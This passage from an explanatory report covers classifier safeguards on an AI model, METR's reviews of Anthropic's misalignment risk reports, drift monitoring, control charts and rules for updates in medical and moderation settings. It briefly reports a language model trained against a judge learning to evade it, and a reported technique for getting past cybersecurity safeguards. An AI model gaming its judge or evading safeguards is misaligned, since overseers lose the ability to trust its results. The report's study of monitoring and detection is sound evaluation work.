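The cost rule from the section on error limits shows why a fallback allows this. Suppose a dangerous answer from the strong model does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 10. Refusing makes sense when the probability of danger is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. Now suppose that the weaker model answers most harmless requests well enough for a wrongful fallback to do only 2 units of harm, but that it would also give a dangerous user a tenth of the help. Each correct fallback then prevents 900 units of harm instead of 1,000:

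act when *p* > 2 ÷ (2 + 900), or about 0.2%

The company can therefore act on much weaker suspicion, but false alarms may still do more harm to users in total. If the lower cut-off produces ten times as many false alarms and each does a fifth of the harm, the total harm doubles. The argument also depends on the weaker model being clearly less dangerous, so the company has to test that model's answers to the flagged requests as well.

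The two-stage classifier works on the same principle. Its first stage can flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag only triggers a closer look, and the whole system refuses just 0.05%.

Users can object to a fallback only if they know about it. At launch, Fable 5 had another set of safeguards for requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic wrote in its system card, quoted by Willison (2026), that these would "not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness without switching to another model. Users who got a poor answer couldn't have told a false alarm from an ordinary failure, so Anthropic would have lost most of the complaints that could reveal errors. After criticism from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would get a reason.

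In June, Amazon researchers reported a weakness in the cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a different update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Judging either change would require the false positive and miss rates from before and after it.

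Users can now turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to deter organised attacks on the safeguards. It charges only for requests involving biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) and the development of advanced language models, where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Starting with these areas is sensible because charging makes a false alarm slightly worse for the user, but their false positive rates could still be high.

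### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* brings together much of this evidence. In the August 2026 edition, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The review was relatively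 lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The doubt about detection matters because a favourable report is weak evidence if the methods often miss a higher risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out 80% confident that the risk is low, and that Anthropic's methods report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also report a low risk 70% of the time when the risk is higher, the favourable result raises the reader's confidence only to 84%. If they make that mistake only 10% of the time, the reader's confidence rises to 97%. A developer can measure the first rate by testing models it believes are safe. To estimate how often its methods miss a higher risk, it has to build models with hidden faults and check whether the methods find them.

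A pass that depends on a model's limited capabilities also stops being valid as models improve. The next model might be able to do much more damage, and evidence about the old model wouldn't show that the safeguards could contain the new one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have already saturated, which means models do so well on them that the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

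METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. It agreed with the claim, but only because of later evidence from other sources, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

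Anthropic also sets its own thresholds. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Careful readers can honestly disagree about such a threshold, but the company that benefits from a pass shouldn't settle the question.

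Anthropic argues that several kinds of evidence together support a low rating. It says that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the rest. It also publishes the limitations of this argument. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei has defended the company's changes to safety policy as necessary for flexibility and has pointed to costly precautions such as its strict biology filters.

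The argument for flexibility is fair while nobody has a settled way to measure these risks, since a fixed threshold could easily turn out to measure the wrong thing. But it better supports changing a threshold between models than during a model's assessment. Before testing its next model, a company could publish its reasons for changing the threshold and have an outside body approve the new one.

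Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. But such access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the findings. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed. A regulator with a right to see the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without making the information public.

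## Drift, updates and withdrawal

When a classifier passes a gate, the result applies to one version of it, tested on cases from one period under the rules in force at the time. The version, the cases and the rules can all change after release, and so can the behaviour of the people or AI systems the classifier judges. The classifier may then make more mistakes without visible sign of a fault.

### Four kinds of change

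The cases a classifier receives may change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a platform gains users in another country. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that linked changes in performance to patients' ages, laboratory tests, scanner manufacturers and the pandemic. The quickest signal is a shift in the inputs or in the share of cases the classifier flags, because an operator can measure both without labels. But such a shift is only a reason to investigate, because it is very hard to predict from these signals whether performance has changed (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*).

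Precision can fall just because true cases have become rarer. Some hospitals may therefore prefer to track lift, which Andersen and colleagues found in one of their sources:

lift = precision ÷ base rate

For a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision drops from 3.5% to 1.8% if the base rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, but lift stays between 17 and 18. Lift is less useful for common conditions. If the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, lift rises from 6.7 to 9.7, although the classifier has not improved.

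The rules may change too, for example when a platform rewrites its policy on hate speech or doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. The operator usually knows the date of the change in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for errors to appear. Experts can relabel part of the old test set under the new rule. If 7% of those labels change, a classifier that applied the old rule perfectly would be right on only 93% of those items.

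People also learn what a classifier catches, and they misspell slurs or put text inside images to get past it. OpenAI's experiment with cheating on programming tasks showed that a language model trained against a judge can also learn to evade it. The number of flags may then fall, which looks like an improvement. To detect evasion, auditors need to look for misses in a random sample of unflagged items. User reports about posts that the classifier passed can give an earlier warning.

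Finally, the classifier itself may change. Its developer may retrain it, or a supplier may replace the model underlying a judge. An operator can detect this by running the same few hundred items through the classifier every day and comparing the verdicts with the original ones. Language models vary a little between runs, so the operator must first measure the normal variation. If two of 500 verdicts usually differ and one morning 40 do, something in the classifier or the software around it has changed.

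A single measure of accuracy can miss any of these changes. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chi and colleagues in which a model's calibration got worse while its ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable. If the same thing happened on a platform that closes accounts scoring above 0.95, the platform could close many more innocent accounts with little change in AUC.

### When acting on outputs spoils the evidence

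Once people act on a classifier's outputs, they change the outcomes testers would use to check it. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 monthly patients would fall ill without early treatment. The classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the illnesses.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Doctors treat flagged patients |
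|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 80 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who fall ill | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Measured precision | 47% | 12% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. If the treatment always worked, the classifier's measured sensitivity would be zero. If the developer retrained it on these records, it could learn that the patients most in need of treatment were at low risk. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which this kind of feedback made successful models appear to get worse. In that study, monitoring that accounted for the feedback could prevent harmful retraining.

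Moderation has the same problem. Nobody can report a post after the platform has removed it, so user reports can reveal posts the classifier missed but not whether its removals were correct.

The remedy is to label a random sample of cases regardless of the classifier's output. A platform can save copies of random flagged and unflagged posts and have reviewers label them without seeing the output. It can still remove flagged posts straight away, so the main burden is reviewers' time. Checking 300 flagged and 1,500 unflagged posts a week, at a minute each, would take 30 hours.

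The remedy does far more harm in medicine, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. The hospital could withhold alerts for a random 5% of patients. Each month, this group would include about five patients who would fall ill without early treatment. The classifier would flag four of them, and treatment would have protected three of those four. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 246 such patients. This would take about four years and cause roughly 148 avoidable illnesses.

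No hospital could justify withholding alerts for sepsis, but it might be acceptable for a mild condition or where doctors doubt that early treatment works. Otherwise, specialists can read a random sample of patient records up to the time of the prediction, with the alerts and later treatment hidden, and judge who needed help. Their judgement is a weaker reference label than a real outcome, but collecting it doesn't put patients at risk.

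Andersen and colleagues note that monitoring patients' outcomes may sometimes be better than monitoring the accuracy of predictions. In the example, the number of patients who fall ill drops from 100 to 40, which correctly suggests that the system helps. The hospital would still need a comparison group to rule out other causes, such as a milder flu season.

### A monitoring rule in operation

A monitoring rule specifies what auditors measure, how often, and which results require action. One common tool is a control chart, a graph of results over time with upper and lower lines that chance variation rarely crosses.

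Suppose that 3% of a moderation classifier's flags were wrong when it passed the gate, and that auditors label 300 random flags each week. They expect about nine errors. With *e* for the normal error rate and *n* for the weekly sample, the lines are:

warning level = *e* + 2 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

stop level = *e* + 3 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

The warning level is about 5%, or 15 errors, and the stop level is about 6%, or 18 errors. If nothing has changed, the classifier will reach the warning level by chance about twice a year and the stop level about once every four years. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the classifier has a slightly better than even chance of reaching the stop level each week.

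The chart is slower to detect small changes. A rise to 4.5% would take about seven weeks on average to trigger a stop. If the operator also stops after two warnings in a row, the average falls to between five and six weeks, and false stops become only a little more common. The operator also needs a chart for misses, since a classifier that flags fewer and fewer cases can keep very high precision. The lines don't replace the gate's own error limit. If that limit is 4%, a classifier that settles at 4.5% should not stay in service just because it is below the warning level.

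After a warning, staff check for missing inputs and recent updates, and auditors label a second sample. After a stop signal, a named person switches the classifier off or limits it to giving advice. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and shouldn't have to ask permission from a manager whose budget depends on the automation. An operator shouldn't have to rely on complaints, as the University of Michigan did when nurses' complaints led it to switch off its Epic sepsis alerts.

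Switching off a classifier is realistic only if something can replace it. If the classifier makes 10,000 decisions a day and a reviewer can make 400, the platform needs 25 reviewers. With only ten, the backlog will grow by 6,000 cases a day, and managers will be under great pressure to turn the classifier back on before anyone has found the fault. The platform could train staff from other teams to help, or limit human review to the most harmful kinds of content. Going back to the previous version is quicker, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. The platform should also run without the classifier for a day now and then to test whether the staffing plan works.

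### What hospitals do

Researchers know little about how hospitals monitor their models. Andersen and colleagues searched for descriptions of monitoring methods up to November 2023 and found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Most sources used familiar measures such as sensitivity and AUC, with little explanation of why. Andersen and colleagues found one guideline, which gave limited advice on which measures or statistics to use.

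El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and assessed 153 articles in full, of which 18 qualified. Few of these studied monitoring in live use, and none was a prospective trial of whether monitoring helps patients. Studies from radiology and wealthy countries dominated. The review found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

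Some of the 18 studies describe useful methods. In a 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues, consultants gave cases a second reading, and staff tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions. These methods can reveal misses that checking only flagged cases would not. Cook and colleagues (2026) monitored technical failures and user feedback as well as accuracy, and described changing the rules for sending images to the software and replacing a model. Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that hospitals differed widely in how they reported monitoring their models.

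These reviews can't establish how many hospitals monitor well, because a hospital may have a good system and never publish anything about it, and El Arab and colleagues excluded unpublished reports and suppliers' documents. But hospitals that want to copy a proven method have few to choose from. The rule in the previous section is standard statistics, but no trial has shown that it leads to better care.

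The lack of evidence on retirement is a problem because a classifier can stay in use long after its purpose has gone. An operator can decide at the start which events will trigger retirement, such as a better treatment making the prediction useless, the supplier ending support, or a year in which nobody could collect enough labels to check the classifier. Before retiring the classifier, staff should find any other systems that use its scores. They should also keep its past outputs and final version so that people can still appeal old decisions.

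### Rules for updates

Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a classifier that nobody has tested. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an approved medical device generally has to apply to the regulator again. If it had to do this every time it retrained a model, it might delay improvements that patients need.

A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these applications. The company submits the plan with the device, and if the regulator authorises both, it can later make the planned changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

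1. A list of specific changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.
2. A protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The agency issued a newer version in August 2025 with the same three elements. The examples below are from the 2024 text.

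A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting similar equipment from other makers, or improving performance for a group of patients within the approved population. The device generally has to keep its approved purpose. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions may run on two more smartphones, because their cameras meet the plan's specifications and the software performs equally well on them. The maker would need a new application to add a heat-sensing camera that isn't in the plan. It would also need one to release a version for patients to use themselves, because the plan doesn't cover the risks of use without a clinician.

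The company tests each new version on data kept separate from training and compares the results with those of both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original prevents the gradual decline described in the section on error limits. If the margin is two percentage points from the original, a second loss of two points would fail because the total loss would be four. If a change fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

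In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company then needs to submit a new application, even if the results are good. This is sensible, because a company that could change the reference labels after the fact could make almost any update pass.

The weakness of these plans is that the company both runs the tests and decides whether the update passed. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under a plan were adequate, even when it reviews a later application from the company. It does ask how the company will monitor the device and what criteria, if any, the company has for returning to an earlier version. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

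The government published the final UK standards for detecting terrorism and child abuse content in September 2026. Ofcom's May draft requires a developer to have good procedures for keeping performance steady across updates, and to monitor and report any decline. Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* gives sample questions on this. A developer earns full marks for updating its test data regularly, with clear triggers, and only one point for occasional updates. Another question covers checks that retraining has not made the software less fair, and a developer earns full marks if the results are independently verified.

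The draft doesn't say which updates would end an accreditation. The software company Cyacomb asked for guidance on this, and Ofcom replied in May 2026 that it would consider the matter when it set up the scheme. Developers will also have to renew accreditation at intervals. Software updated monthly could go through 36 versions during the longest possible Technology Notice, and the last might have little in common with the one Ofcom assessed. Until Ofcom decides, a cautious developer has a reason to avoid updates, even though people who share illegal material keep changing their methods. A list of permitted changes, like the American one, would solve much of this problem.

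Companies that use language models as judges have no regulator to ask. They usually fix the exact version of the model and test any replacement on the old labelled set before switching. Comparing only the total scores can miss new mistakes. Suppose the old judge was right on 180 of 200 answers and the new one on 182. The new judge may have corrected 16 mistakes and made 14 new ones. If it accepts harmful answers in most of those 14 cases, it is worse than the old judge despite its higher score.

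The old set also can't show whether the incoming cases have changed, and its items may have got into the new model's training data, so testers should add a fresh sample each time. The old and new judges should also score the same recent answers for a while. If the old judge flags 3% of them and the new one flags 4%, the company will know that a rise of about one point after the switch comes from the judge, not the chatbot. The company has to run this comparison before the supplier withdraws the old version.

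### When an update sends a classifier back to the start

An update should return a classifier to the earliest step whose evidence it makes unreliable. For the steps in the opening section, a reasonable scheme would be:

| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| Repair that should leave every output the same | Check on the fixed set of items only |
| New operating point | Error limits, with an audit of the cases whose outcome changes |
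| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | Held-out audit on fresh items, then a short silent trial |
| New camera, file format or language | Held-out audit for the new inputs, then a silent trial |
| Different underlying model | Agreement with human raters |
| New rule or definition | Reference labels |
| New purpose | Reference labels |

If a platform wants to give an unchanged classifier more authority, the reference labels may still be good, but the error limits need review because mistakes will do more harm. Small technical changes also need more scrutiny than they usually get. The infant kidney model failed mainly because the image format was different, which few people would have expected to matter.

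The main objection to strict retesting is that it delays updates. If every update takes two months to test, an operator may keep using a classifier that gets worse each week. This objection is strong during a new spam attack or after a supplier finds a security flaw. In those cases, the operator can release the update early with less authority, for example by sending its flags to reviewers instead of removing posts, and set a date by which it must pass the normal tests. If it hasn't passed by then, it should be withdrawn automatically, because an emergency version that seems to work is easy to leave in place.
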